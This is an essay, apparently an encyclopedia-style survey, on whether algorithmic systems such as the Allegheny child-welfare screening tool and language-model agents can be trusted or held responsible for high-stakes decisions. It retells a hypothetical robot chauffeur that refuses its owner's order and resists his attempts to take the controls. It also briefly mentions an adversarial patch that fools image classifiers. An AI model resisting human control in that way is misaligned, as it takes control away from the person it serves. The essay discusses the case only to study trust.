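# Can algorithmic systems be trustworthy or responsible agents for high-stakes decisions?

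## The question, the cases and the basic concepts

An algorithmic system is software that takes in data and produces a score, a recommendation, a decision or an action. Examples range from a risk formula that a clerk could calculate by hand to a language-model agent that operates other programs. Lenders, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use such systems in decisions about people, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can properly trust one or hold it responsible for what it does. The concepts of trust, agency and responsibility come from dealings between people, where they are associated with motives, understanding and freedom. Few philosophers think that current algorithms have motives, understanding or freedom.

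A short statement of the sceptical view has circulated online since 2017, in a photograph of a page supposedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course. The page reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and, underneath, "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision." The attribution to IBM may well be right, but nobody has confirmed it. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, reports that the person who posted the image lost the original in a flood in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. IBM's own website still carries the line. There, Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and answers "Maybe" to the question of whether AI should make management decisions.

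### The argument and its three questions

According to the IBM line, computers must never make management decisions because they can never be held accountable. This moves from a claim about what computers are to a claim about what people ought to do, and it relies on an unstated assumption that whoever or whatever makes a management decision must itself be accountable for it. Someone could accept the premise but reject that assumption, arguing that the official who adopts a formula can answer for its results. Someone else could reject the premise, arguing that machines can be accountable in a limited sense, and still keep computers away from such decisions because they make too many mistakes.

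In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze gives a reason for the missing assumption. When a human adviser turns down a loan application, the applicant can ask for the adviser's reasons, dispute them, and complain to a supervisor or a regulator. A computer can process only the inputs its designers provided for, so a student who would qualify for a better offer may have no way to point this out. Goetze argues that greater accuracy would not solve the problem, because even the most accurate system can make errors and someone has to answer for them. This is a good argument for holding someone accountable, but a weaker argument that the decider must be the one held accountable. Goetze's own remedy would allow a computer to go on deciding, as long as its developers and the institutions that deploy it take responsibility for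 its decisions and replace it if they cannot explain them.

Three questions need separate answers. Does trust, agency or responsibility apply to algorithmic systems at all? If one of them does, does that justify letting a system make high-stakes decisions? Does any existing system qualify?

The fact that a concept such as moral agency or responsibility applies to someone does not by itself justify giving that person a decision. A surgeon who operates drunk is a moral agent and fully responsible for what she does, but she should not be allowed to operate. The same must hold for machines. Nor does delegation always require that the concept apply, since householders let a thermostat run the heating although nobody holds it responsible for anything. Even if everyone agreed on a standard that would justify delegation, they would still have to establish whether any system in use meets it, much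 as an airline with a sound test for pilots still has to find out which applicants can land a plane.

### Stakes, delegation and two cases

The decisions in dispute differ from the thermostat's mostly in their stakes. A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously damage someone's life, health, liberty, family or livelihood. Whether a decision qualifies can depend on whose losses one counts. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, contrasted ordering a queue of patients, where a mistake could kill, with automated lending, which he classed as relatively low-stakes because at worst borrowers default and the company goes to court. Those are the lender's losses, but a shopkeeper who needs a loan to stay in business can lose their livelihood if it is refused.

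Delegation means letting a system settle a matter that a person would otherwise have settled, and it comes in three degrees:

- The system advises. It puts a score or a recommendation in front of a person, and nothing happens until that person acts.
- The system decides subject to review. Its output takes effect unless someone steps in.
- The system decides alone. Its output stands, because nobody has the job of checking it.

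Even advice hands something over. A person who receives a single score no longer settles how much weight each fact behind it should carry.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool operates partly at the level of advice and partly at the level of reviewable decision. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used it since August 2016 on reports of possible child abuse or neglect. State rules require an immediate investigation of some allegations. The county calls the rest general protective service referrals, and staff may open an investigation ("screen in") or dismiss the report ("screen out"). General protective service referrals made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

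A call screener records the report, checks it against official records and adds the relevant members of the household. The screener then runs the model on the county's linked data with one click. For the first version, these data came from 21 sources, including child protection files, records of publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and county jail bookings. The model weighed more than a hundred factors for each child using logistic regression, a method that multiplies each factor by a weight fitted to past cases, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The tool reports the risk on a scale from 1 to 20, and staff see the highest score of any child in the referral. In early 2017, roughly one referral in ten got no score because the county had too little data on anyone involved.

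The score is an indirect measure of abuse. Developers built the first model from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014 to predict both repeat referral and removal from the home (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Later versions predict only the probability that a judge will order the child out of the home within two years. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. Removal is a court's response to suspected harm, but some harm never reaches a court, and a court can be wrong.

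From the start, supervisors could override a score high enough to make an investigation "mandatory", and under the tool's first version only 61 percent of referrals with such scores led to an investigation. Yet the tool is usually described as requiring an investigation above a threshold score and leaving the decision to a human screener below it. Another county page with the same title, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also states that at the highest scores the allegations "must be investigated".

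By April 2024 the county had replaced the word with defaults. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects dismissal. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. In all other cases staff see the number and choose for themselves. The tool therefore makes a decision, subject to review, when either label applies, and otherwise only advises. A screener who sees the low-risk label cannot tell whether the score was 2 or 12.

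Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score, so it plays no direct part in decisions to remove a child. The screening decision is still high-stakes, because a needless investigation intrudes on a family and a missed one can leave a child in danger.

A language-model agent is a less clear-cut case. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and generates text in reply to text. An agent is such a model with tools attached, so that its output can send a message, change a record or move money. A welfare office might let an agent read claimants' files, write to claimants and suspend payments. The agent could draft letters for a caseworker to sign, which is advice. It could suspend payments overnight, with a caseworker reviewing the suspensions in the morning. Or the suspensions could stand unchecked. The same program could be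 used in all three arrangements, so the degree of delegation depends on the permissions and the staffing as much as on the software.

Another difference is that the Allegheny tool returns a score on a fixed scale, while the agent chooses from an open range of actions and performs several in sequence. A caseworker who reviews the suspended payment may therefore never see the file that the agent misread three steps earlier.

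### Trust, agency and responsibility

To rely on something is to plan on its happening, whether or not one is certain that it will. Someone who sets an alarm clock relies on it, and if it breaks she is late and disappointed. If a friend promised to wake her and didn't bother, she has a complaint against the friend that she could never have against the clock. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in this way in 1986, writing that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Carolyn McLeod's entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the contrast from this remark.

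Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is. Baier proposed an expectation of goodwill. Russell Hardin proposed an expectation that the other person's self-interest includes one's own interests, and others have proposed a moral commitment. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of the later literature for ignoring Baier's words "or at least let down". Those words are relevant to machines because people do say that an old car let them down, but hardly anyone would say that it betrayed them, so betrayal distinguishes trust from reliance more sharply than being let down does.

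Reliability and trustworthiness are properties of the thing or person being relied on or trusted. Reliability is consistent success at a task, both in actual cases and in relevantly similar possible ones. An alarm clock that has rung every morning for a year but would stay silent after a power cut is less reliable than its record suggests. Trustworthiness is whatever makes trust well placed, and it is disputed whether this amounts to more than reliability.

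Agency also has a thin and a thick sense. Minimal agency is the capacity to select and carry out responses to inputs. Attributing it to a system doesn't imply that the system is conscious or understands morality. A lift controller exercises minimal agency when someone presses a button on the fourth floor and it sends the nearest car. Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly, which on most accounts requires acting for moral reasons. A passenger exercises it when he holds the door because he sees a woman coming on crutches. A sensor that detects her may keep the door open just as long, but it does so without considering what she needs.

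Most analyses of responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012): the person helped cause the outcome and had some control over it, she knew or could have known what might follow, and she acted freely. A driver whose car knocks down a cyclist therefore has an excuse if another car pushed hers into him, if her brakes failed a day after a garage passed them as sound, or if a hijacker was holding a gun to her head. Causing an outcome is not enough for responsibility. A young child can cause one without being the kind of agent it makes sense to blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

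The Allegheny tool clearly makes a causal contribution to screening decisions, but it is less clear that it has knowledge or freedom. Goetze is confident that no existing computer has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, whatever these turn out to involve. The word "autonomous" can mislead here, because in computer science it usually means performing complex tasks for long periods without human intervention, while in moral philosophy it means acting on thoughts and motives of one's own. Determinism alone does not settle whether a system is free. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that freedom is the absence of compulsion, and on that view a fully determined being can be free. It would still need choices of its own that compulsion could thwart.

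The same conditions apply to the people around a system. If none of them controlled a harmful output or could have foreseen it, there may be a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly to blame for the harm and the system cannot be blamed either.

Philosophers also distinguish kinds of responsibility by what they expose a person to. David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory needs three conceptions of responsibility. Attributability means that an action expresses the agent's own character or values, as when a dinner guest turns every conversation back to himself and the others attribute it to vanity. Answerability means being open to a demand for one's reasons. A colleague who moves a meeting at short notice owes an explanation, even if the reason was excellent. Accountability means being a fitting target of blame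 and sanction, like a neighbour who dents a borrowed car and lies about it. Angela Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title, defended a unified account instead.

The division helps in interpreting the IBM line, whoever is right about the theory. The line uses the word "accountable", but Goetze's loan applicant first wants reasons, which is a matter of answerability, and then wants the error corrected. Blame and punishment come later, if at all. A machine that could give its real reasons and revise its decisions would partly meet the applicant's demands, even though punishing it would be pointless.

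### How to weaken a notion

Philosophers who want to call machines "trustworthy" or "responsible" generally list the conditions of the full concept, remove the ones that machines lack, and keep the name for what is left. The step that needs care is deciding what people are still entitled to do when a machine meets only the remaining conditions.

On McLeod's account, trusting someone means accepting some vulnerability and counting on the person's competence and willingness. A machine has no willingness in the ordinary sense, so only vulnerability and competence apply. A supervisor is still entitled to plan on the tool's scores as far as the evidence of its competence supports, and to be disappointed when it fails, but she is not obviously entitled to stop checking it. McLeod points out that trusting involves leaving the other person some discretion, and that beyond a certain threshold, the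 more one monitors a person, the less one trusts them. Leaving a colleague discretion is justified partly by her willingness to use it well, whereas a supervisor deciding how much discretion to leave a machine has only its record to go on.

Schlick, and later J. J. C. Smart, similarly reduced the concept of responsibility, with human beings in mind. For Schlick, the question of who is responsible concerns only "the correct point of application of the motive", that is, whom a reward or a punishment would influence. Desert and resentment play no part. This account might apply to a machine-learning model, since penalties for error during training change its later outputs, and it would entitle developers to correct the model. R. Jay Wallace objected that such an account leaves out the attitudes essential to blame, which are directed at the wrongdoer for what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia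 of Philosophy adds a harsher objection, that if only good consequences count, they could in exceptional cases favour treating people known to be innocent as blameworthy. Wallace's objection is more pressing for software. If a county retrains its model after a needless investigation, it makes another mistake less likely, but the family it investigated may still want to know who answers for what happened to them.

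## Why trust in the full sense seems to exclude algorithms

A supervisor who plans around the Allegheny scores relies on the tool. Whether she could also trust it depends on what trust requires beyond reliance. Philosophers have proposed goodwill, responsiveness, a certain kind of self-interest, commitment, and a readiness to feel betrayed. On each proposal, an algorithm seems to be the wrong sort of thing to trust, though not always for the same reason.

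### What trust adds to reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. She described a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Local people may have to keep buying there. They can rely on fear of the new security guards to deter another poisoner, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. But they no longer trust the strangers who pass through the shop, because they have stopped counting on those strangers' good will.

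Her other example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours, according to a well-known story, set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were depending on his habits and not on any good will toward them. They only relied on him, even though he was capable of good will. People can do no more than rely on an algorithm, because it bears nobody good or ill will, however regular its outputs are.

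Karen Jones's 1996 account treats trust as an affective attitude, closer to an emotion than to a prediction. It combines optimism about another person's goodwill and competence in the matter at hand with an expectation that the person will be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that one is counting on her. The optimism affects how the truster interprets events. When a trusted friend is late, one is more likely to blame traffic than to suspect contempt. An algorithm can be competent, but it has no goodwill and cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it.

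Jones held that only things with wills can have goodwill, and she counted firms and government bodies among them, so she did not restrict trust to human beings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her conclusion: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." She may have meant only organisations by "artificial", but either way, on her account a machine would need a will before it could be trusted.

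Russell Hardin's account of trust doesn't require goodwill. On his account, we trust someone in some matter when we think they have an interest in taking our interests seriously, typically because they want the relationship to continue. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. It isn't enough for two people's interests to coincide. A mechanic who wants a customer back next year has a reason to care whether her brakes work, whereas a stranger driving the same way merely shares her wish for a clear road. An algorithm doesn't meet Hardin's condition because it has no interests, though the lender or hospital that runs it may have an interest in taking other people's interests seriously.

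Katherine Hawley argues that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. This explains why nobody distrusts a neighbour for failing to feed the cat if the neighbour never agreed to. A program can print "I will renew your prescription", but if no prescription arrives, the pharmacy, not the program, has broken a commitment.

Richard Holton distinguished trust from reliance by the truster's attitude. He borrowed the idea of a participant stance from P. F. Strawson, meaning the attitude people take toward those they deal with as fellow participants in a relationship, whom they can resent or thank. For Holton, to trust someone is to rely on her while taking this stance, ready to feel betrayed if she fails and grateful if she succeeds. A person can take this stance toward a machine, but an algorithm is not a fitting target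 for gratitude or a sense of betrayal.

### Ryan's argument

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines in 2019 that called for "trustworthy AI". They applied the word to the designers and organisations behind a system and to the social arrangements around it, but also to the technology itself. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepted that people can trust designers and organisations and denied that they can trust the technology. He confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and it runs roughly as follows:

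1. On affective accounts such as Baier's and Jones's, a trustee must act out of goodwill toward the truster.
2. On normative accounts, which concern what a trustee ought to do, others must be able to hold the trustee responsible for a failure.
3. AI has no feelings, and so no goodwill, and nobody can properly hold it responsible.
4. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that she will perform, whatever her motive. AI fits this account, but the account describes only reliance.

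Ryan concludes that AI can be reliable but never trustworthy.

The claim about goodwill depends on consciousness. Ryan grants that engineers might give a system something like motivational states. But if it cannot consciously feel anything, he argues, nothing matters to it, and so it cannot care about the person who depends on it. Jones's firms and government bodies complicate this argument, since a tax office has no feelings of its own. If its procedures could amount to goodwill, it would be harder to explain why a program's could not. Ryan can answer that people who trust an organisation are trusting its members. He says something close to this about eBay, whose users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company or its staff to deal with fraud. He leaves open whether an organisation is more than its members, though his case against machines is stronger if it is not.

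The claim about responsibility seems secure for responsibility in the full sense. A friend who promises to keep a secret, then learns that it concerns a kidnapped politician held in a basement, has to judge whether to break the promise. Ryan holds that normative trust requires the trusted party to understand the relationship, to be able to make that judgement, and to be able to take the blame for making it badly. No scoring tool comes close to meeting these requirements. Philosophers who accept reduced forms of responsibility would have to show that one of those forms can also support trust.

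The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes some resistance to the idea that the possibility of betrayal sets trust apart. People's feelings toward machines also complicate the matter. Ryan discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani about "Johnny-Bot", an imaginary robot chauffeur. In the story, Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, and he orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses and resists his attempts to take the controls. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since it could not have done otherwise. Ryan calls this misplaced trust.

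That seems right, but it also weakens one of Ryan's claims. He often writes that AI lacks "the capacity to be trusted", as though nobody could trust it even by mistake. But on Holton's account, someone who is ready to feel betrayed by a machine does trust it. Ryan does have good grounds for saying that such trust is always misplaced, and that is enough to warn people against it.

Ryan's dismissal of the rational account is his most disputable step. He supports it with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but few people would call him trustworthy. Ryan also draws on Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may still differ about whether to trust him. Former enemies, for example, sign peace treaties despite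 each other's records. The treaty example is weaker than it looks, because a government can base its prediction on more than the record. It may expect an old enemy to keep the peace because war has become too expensive for both.

Ryan's version of the rational account also omits a condition on motive from Hardin's, the best-known version, which requires the trusted party to want to preserve the relationship. The employer's fear of sanctions protects his staff, but he doesn't want to preserve his relationship with them, so Hardin could agree that they don't trust him. An algorithm fails Hardin's condition too. This supports Ryan's conclusion, since one leading account excludes machines without mentioning goodwill or blame. AI satisfies only an account that reduces trust to prediction, on which anyone who expects a weather app's forecast to be accurate trusts the app.

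Bare prediction could still be called a kind of trust. Several philosophers have built accounts of trust that admit machines, and critics reply that these accounts describe only reliability. Donati, in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, argues both against dismissing trust in artificial agents and against applying frameworks of "genuine" trust to them. For someone handing over a decision, what the prediction depends on matters more than whether it is called trust. The employer's staff has reason to monitor whether the sanctions remain in force. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic program needs to know whether its patients still resemble those on whom the developers tested it, because the program has no concern for patients that would keep up its performance if they don't.

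### Trust as a signal of dependence

Ryan's argument starts from definitions, and a critic can always propose different ones. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, starts instead from what trust is for. He answers three objections to the sceptical view: that some people do experience trust in AI, that people trust animals and institutions, and that relations between humans and AI may need their own standard. His answer uses genealogies of trust by Jones and Thomas Simpson, which explain the concept by asking what human need it serves.

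People need one another's help and are vulnerable when they depend on it. Trusting someone reduces this vulnerability because it lets them know you are counting on them, and a trustworthy person treats that as an extra reason to come through, though not always a decisive one. A friend keeps a secret partly because someone trusted her with it. But expecting a car to keep going does not make it less likely to break down. Al makes the same point about current AI systems in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary for general readers. Trusting YouTube's algorithm will not make it recommend better videos, and blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not improve it.

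Al applies this test to animals and institutions. He argues that a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust is not trustworthy, even if its care is perfect. A dog can be trustworthy if it responds to the trust its owner places in it, but otherwise it is no better than a parrot that talks on command. Ryan disagrees about dogs. He argues that a dog that tears up the couch can disappoint its owner but not betray him, just like a computer that won't start or a lift that is out of order. Al's view is more plausible, since many dogs do respond to what their owners expect of them. But it also weakens the sceptic's case, because it implies that a trustee need not be capable of taking the blame.

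Al's account has trouble with trust that sends no signal. Baier allowed for unconscious trust and for trust that the trusted person doesn't know about. Someone who falls asleep on a train, for example, trusts the strangers around her without telling them. Al could reply that trust serves its function as a general practice, and that not every instance has to serve it. People who know they are expected to leave sleeping passengers alone will mostly do so, even if no one asks them to.

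Al limited the argument to narrow AI, and language models are a harder case for it. A language model's output depends on what the user types, so adding "I'm counting on you" can change the reply. But the model is responding to the sentence, and a user who depends on the answer just as heavily without saying so gets no benefit. A trustworthy friend often notices that someone is depending on her without being told. A system that detected dependence and responded with more care would come closer to passing Al's test. Al would presumably ask whether the system treated the dependence as a reason for care or had merely learned to produce a different output.

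### Whether anyone should rely on generative AI

Ryan and Al accept reliance on AI. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (*Synthese*), disputes even reliance on generative AI as a source of information. He distinguishes trust in a person from trust in an object, such as a skydiver's trust in a parachute. Trust in an object is largely reliance.

Pritchard proposes a deliberately minimal condition for trusting a person who gives information, which is that she presents what she believes to be true. He uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but one who gave up the beliefs of a religious upbringing because of them might well feel betrayed on learning that she never believed what she taught. Pritchard argues that generative AI cannot meet the condition because it doesn't understand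 its own output and so has no beliefs about it. In this respect it is more like a thermometer, which has no beliefs, than a liar, who disbelieves what she says.

The condition requires far less than goodwill, and an account like Hawley's also supports it, since someone who makes an assertion is normally committed to its truth. But the argument now depends on whether generative systems understand anything. Pritchard leaves the fuller defence of the claim that they don't to other writers, and acknowledges that some researchers dissent. The argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that current models have beliefs of some kind.

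Pritchard's argument about object trust relies on safety, not understanding. He claims that an object is trustworthy only if the desired outcome could not easily fail to occur. A parachute might open 99 percent of the time but have a design flaw that makes it almost fail on every jump. Most skydivers would still refuse to use it. Knowledge also requires safety, he says. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it until she reads the result in a reputable newspaper.

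Pritchard argues that generative AI is like the parachute. It usually gives true answers because its training data favor them, but it also invents facts and sources and usually withdraws an invention as soon as a user objects. He takes this as evidence that the system is indifferent to truth, unlike an expert who makes an honest mistake. He uses "reliability" to mean only a high rate of success. If the word also covers success in relevantly similar possible cases, then reliability includes safety, and Pritchard's complaint is that generative AI is not reliable enough.

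That is partly an empirical complaint, and Pritchard supplies no error rates for particular systems or tasks. A program that copies a drug dose from a verified table may go wrong much less easily than one that composes the dose from patterns in its training data, although both use a language model. His practical advice holds despite this objection. He argues that people can gain knowledge from generative AI if they check its output, but that the output alone is not enough. A caseworker who reads in an agent's summary that a claimant has moved abroad, and suspends the payment, has no other support for the decision unless she also opens the file.

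### When nobody can vouch for the tool

Ryan and Al both say people should place their trust in those who build and use a system. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, gives a reason to doubt that this will always work. In scientific research, nobody can check everything. A biologist who uses a colleague's statistical analysis may lack the training to verify it, so she has to trust that he followed accepted procedures and didn't make up the data. Most philosophers who study how scientists know things together think such trust is indispensable and possible only between agents who can take responsibility. Scientists use peer review, training and records to keep one another in check, but these also require some trust in the people who carry them out.

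Instruments used to fit this picture. A scientist who did not understand a microscope could trust the engineers who did, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its builders. Many AI tools do not allow this kind of trust because of what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called essential epistemic opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone if, given her nature, she cannot know everything relevant to how it produces its results, however much she studies it. Koskinen argues that when a tool is opaque in this way even to its developers, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, including for any value judgements built into it. Scientists then depend on the tool as blindly as they sometimes have to depend on a colleague, but there is no colleague who can answer for it.

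One of Koskinen's examples is a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to attack image classifiers. To a person it looks like a jumble of bright colours, but when it was in the picture, the classifiers labelled all kinds of scenes as a toaster. Koskinen observes that researchers would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster but might miss an equally serious error that looked less ridiculous.

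Juan Durán and Nico Formanek respond to the problem of opacity by arguing that scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque process if testing, past performance and expert knowledge show that it consistently gives accurate results. Koskinen agrees that this describes what many scientists do, but objects that it concerns reliance rather than trust. Another response is that human minds are opaque too, and people trust them. Koskinen replies that a hunch does not count as a justification in science. A researcher may reach a hypothesis by a process she cannot explain, but she has to justify it publicly in a way that others can check, and an opaque tool may not allow this. Koskinen accepts that the problem disappears when scientists use the tool only to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

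Her argument depends on how much understanding responsibility requires. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a manufacturer could still answer for its purity and for what trials had shown. The developers of an opaque classifier can likewise answer for their tests and for their decision to release it. But they cannot explain why it gave a particular result, which is what the affected person wants to know in many high-stakes decisions. Some algorithms can be explained in this way. A statistician can trace a score from the first Allegheny model back through its weights to the records behind it, so someone could vouch for that calculation.

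### "Trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI"

Engineers generally mean something else by "trust". According to *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025), technical fields most commonly hold that people should trust a system if an evaluation has certified that it reliably does what its designers intended. But governments now use the vocabulary of trust and responsibility for a much wider public. Besides the European guidelines, a United States executive order of 2020 promoted "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies, and Chinese principles of 2019 and an Indian policy paper of 2021 used "responsible AI".

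Critics object that these phrases apply words for agents to things that are not agents. Most people will know the policies only by their titles, and may conclude that a certified system deserves trust or carries responsibility. They may then pay less attention to the firm that built it, which some firms would welcome. *AI vs “AI”*, by Lewis, Marsh and Pitt in Technology and Society, parodies a company that boasts that its car drives itself and, when the car crashes, blames the driver for not paying attention. Ryan likewise worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its developers disown what they designed.

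When critics made the case, nobody had tested whether the labels themselves have this effect, though studies have found that people who see humanlike features in a machine are more willing to trust it. The critics argue that even an unproven risk is a good reason to change the labels, because doing so would take little effort. Ryan prefers "reliable AI" and would ask the organisations that use it to be trustworthy. Others suggest "safe" or "explainable" for the technology, and want policies to refer to people being trustworthy about AI. A 2023 United States order, since revoked, came close to this because its title applied "trustworthy" to the development and use of AI.

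"Reliable" is not always an adequate substitute for "trustworthy." A lender's model could predict defaults accurately and consistently while using medical records that the lender had no right to see. *Keep Trusting* defends the phrase "trustworthy AI" on the related ground that it captures the ethical and value-laden aspects of how people design and use these systems. The lender's model does call for a stronger criticism than "unreliable," but the lender is the one who deserves it, and the phrase "trustworthy about AI" would direct the criticism at the lender.

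In 2023, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt made a different criticism, of the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. They argued that the Commission had equated trustworthiness with the acceptability of a system's risks, and had left the judgement of acceptability mainly to technical experts carrying out conformity assessments. A system can pose acceptable risks without being trustworthy. An expert may reasonably find that a screening tool wrongly flags few enough families for a county to use it, but that finding gives a parent in a wrongly flagged family no reason to trust the tool or the county.

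Defenders of the European approach reply that critics take a label too seriously. The expert group's guidelines also set out responsibilities for developers, users and regulators, including mechanisms to ensure accountability before and after a system goes into use, and people can fulfil or betray these responsibilities. This is a fair defence of the guidelines' contents, but it does not answer Laux and his colleagues, who criticised the proposed law, or help a parent who has heard only that the county uses "trustworthy AI".

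## Weaker accounts of trust that admit algorithms

People often say that they trust their cars. *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) describes drivers who trust their own car because it is almost new and well maintained, and distrust the neighbour's because it has not passed a safety test in years. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and cars cannot betray anyone, these drivers are wrong about their own attitudes. Sceptics can answer that people use the word loosely about machines, but several philosophers would rather change the account of trust.

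In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) gives a further reason to change the account of trust: philosophers have not agreed on what trust is, even between people. Accounts based on rational prediction have trouble explaining how a small child in danger trusts a parent without assessing the parent's abilities. Goodwill accounts have trouble with colleagues, who often trust one another's competence with little thought of affection or morals. The argument that machines cannot be trusted because they lack goodwill therefore depends on which account is chosen, and Ferrario thinks that anyone who applies an account of trust between people to machines has to defend that choice.

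Some of the alternatives describe the person who relies on a system, mainly how little she checks or questions it. Others describe whether the system meets some standard. The difference matters for delegation because a caseworker who never opens a file may, in the first sense, completely trust a very bad program.

### Trust as saved effort

Mariarosaria Taddeo wrote in 2009 and 2010 about trust in digital settings, which she called e-trust. She argued that it is a property of relations between agents, and that most writers mistake it for a relation in its own right. Just as a couple's dancing can be fast or slow, one agent's reliance on another can be more or less trusting. The more trusting the reliance is, the less work the first agent has to do to get what it wants.

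Suppose a pharmacy's ordering program gets stock figures from a wholesaler's program. The ordering program shows a high degree of e-trust if it places orders without checking the figures, and very little if it first compares every figure with a second wholesaler's. This description can apply even if neither program has a mind.

But people also save effort for reasons unrelated to trust. A nurse with forty patients may accept a program's recommended doses because she has no time to check them, even though she dreads a mistake. She spends as little effort as a colleague who feels sure of the program, but only the colleague seems to trust it.

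Ferrario builds on Taddeo's idea and tries to say more about when saved effort amounts to trust. He starts from the claim that people expect their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. He explains the first two with Bob, an imaginary lung specialist who uses a program to decide whether an X-ray shows COVID-19. Bob's reliance is appropriate if he follows the program when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance, and ignoring it when it is right is underreliance.

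Bob manages this well but slowly. He studies the program's documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions, and has an engineer build him an interface that shows when the developers last retrained the program. His colleagues get equally good results with much less work. According to Ferrario, Bob and his colleagues differ in trust, which measures how efficiently someone relies on a system. On this account, everyone who relies on something trusts it to some degree.

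Two ordinary ideas support the measure. The first is that people who trust someone a great deal do not monitor them much. Even Baier, who made goodwill central to trust, wrote that it "involves economizing on monitoring". The second, developed by Michele Loi and colleagues, is that trust grows with what one expects to gain from the other's success, and this expectation depends on one's confidence in them. This second idea helps with the nurse's case, since her low confidence counts against her trusting the program. It also helps with Bob's case if his hospital requires a fixed series of checks, because his trust can grow with his confidence even though he cannot reduce his monitoring.

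Calibration, the third expectation, means that people should base their reliance on what the system can actually do. Ferrario equates a system's trustworthiness with these capabilities, which include accuracy, safety, robustness and transparency.

To see how the account would work in practice, suppose a welfare office uses a program to decide 1,000 emergency housing claims a month, and the program gets 2 percent of them wrong. A caseworker's check costs £5 and always catches an error. An uncaught error costs the office £150 to put right later. A check is worth making when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost exceeds £5, so checking every claim makes sense only if the error rate is above about 3.3 percent. But 15 of the 20 wrong decisions are among 200 claims with unusual features. Each error also costs the claimant £450 in rent arrears and moving expenses, which the office may or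 may not count.

| Claims checked | Cost of checking | Errors left | Total cost at £150 per error (office only) | Total cost at £600 per error (office and claimants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | £5,000 | 0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| The unusual 200 | £1,000 | 5 | £1,750 | £4,000 |
| None | £0 | 20 | £3,000 | £12,000 |

Checking only the unusual claims is cheapest in both columns, so on this account the office should trust the program with ordinary claims and check the rest, which is useful advice. If the office couldn't identify the unusual claims, it would have to check everything or nothing. Checking nothing would be cheaper for the office but much more expensive once claimants' losses were included. A level of trust that is efficient for the office may therefore be reckless for the people whose claims it decides, and the idea of efficiency doesn't determine whose losses to include.

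Checking less also gives the office less evidence of errors. If a new claim form raised the error rate among ordinary claims to 5 percent, the office would not find out until claimants complained. Calibrated trust has to match the current error rate, so the office can stay calibrated only if somebody keeps checking at least a sample of ordinary claims.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, raise a more basic objection to an earlier version of the account. In that version, a doctor monitors a system to establish that it is reliable and begins to trust it once she feels no further need to monitor it. Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should require constant monitoring. People rely on plenty of things without updating their beliefs about them, so a doctor who stops checking may simply be relying on the system in the usual way. Ferrario's newer version avoids part of this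 objection because it no longer presents trust as a step beyond reliance. But it does so by agreeing that reliance is the important relation, and Ferrario himself says that trust may eventually have to "pass the torch" to reliance.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

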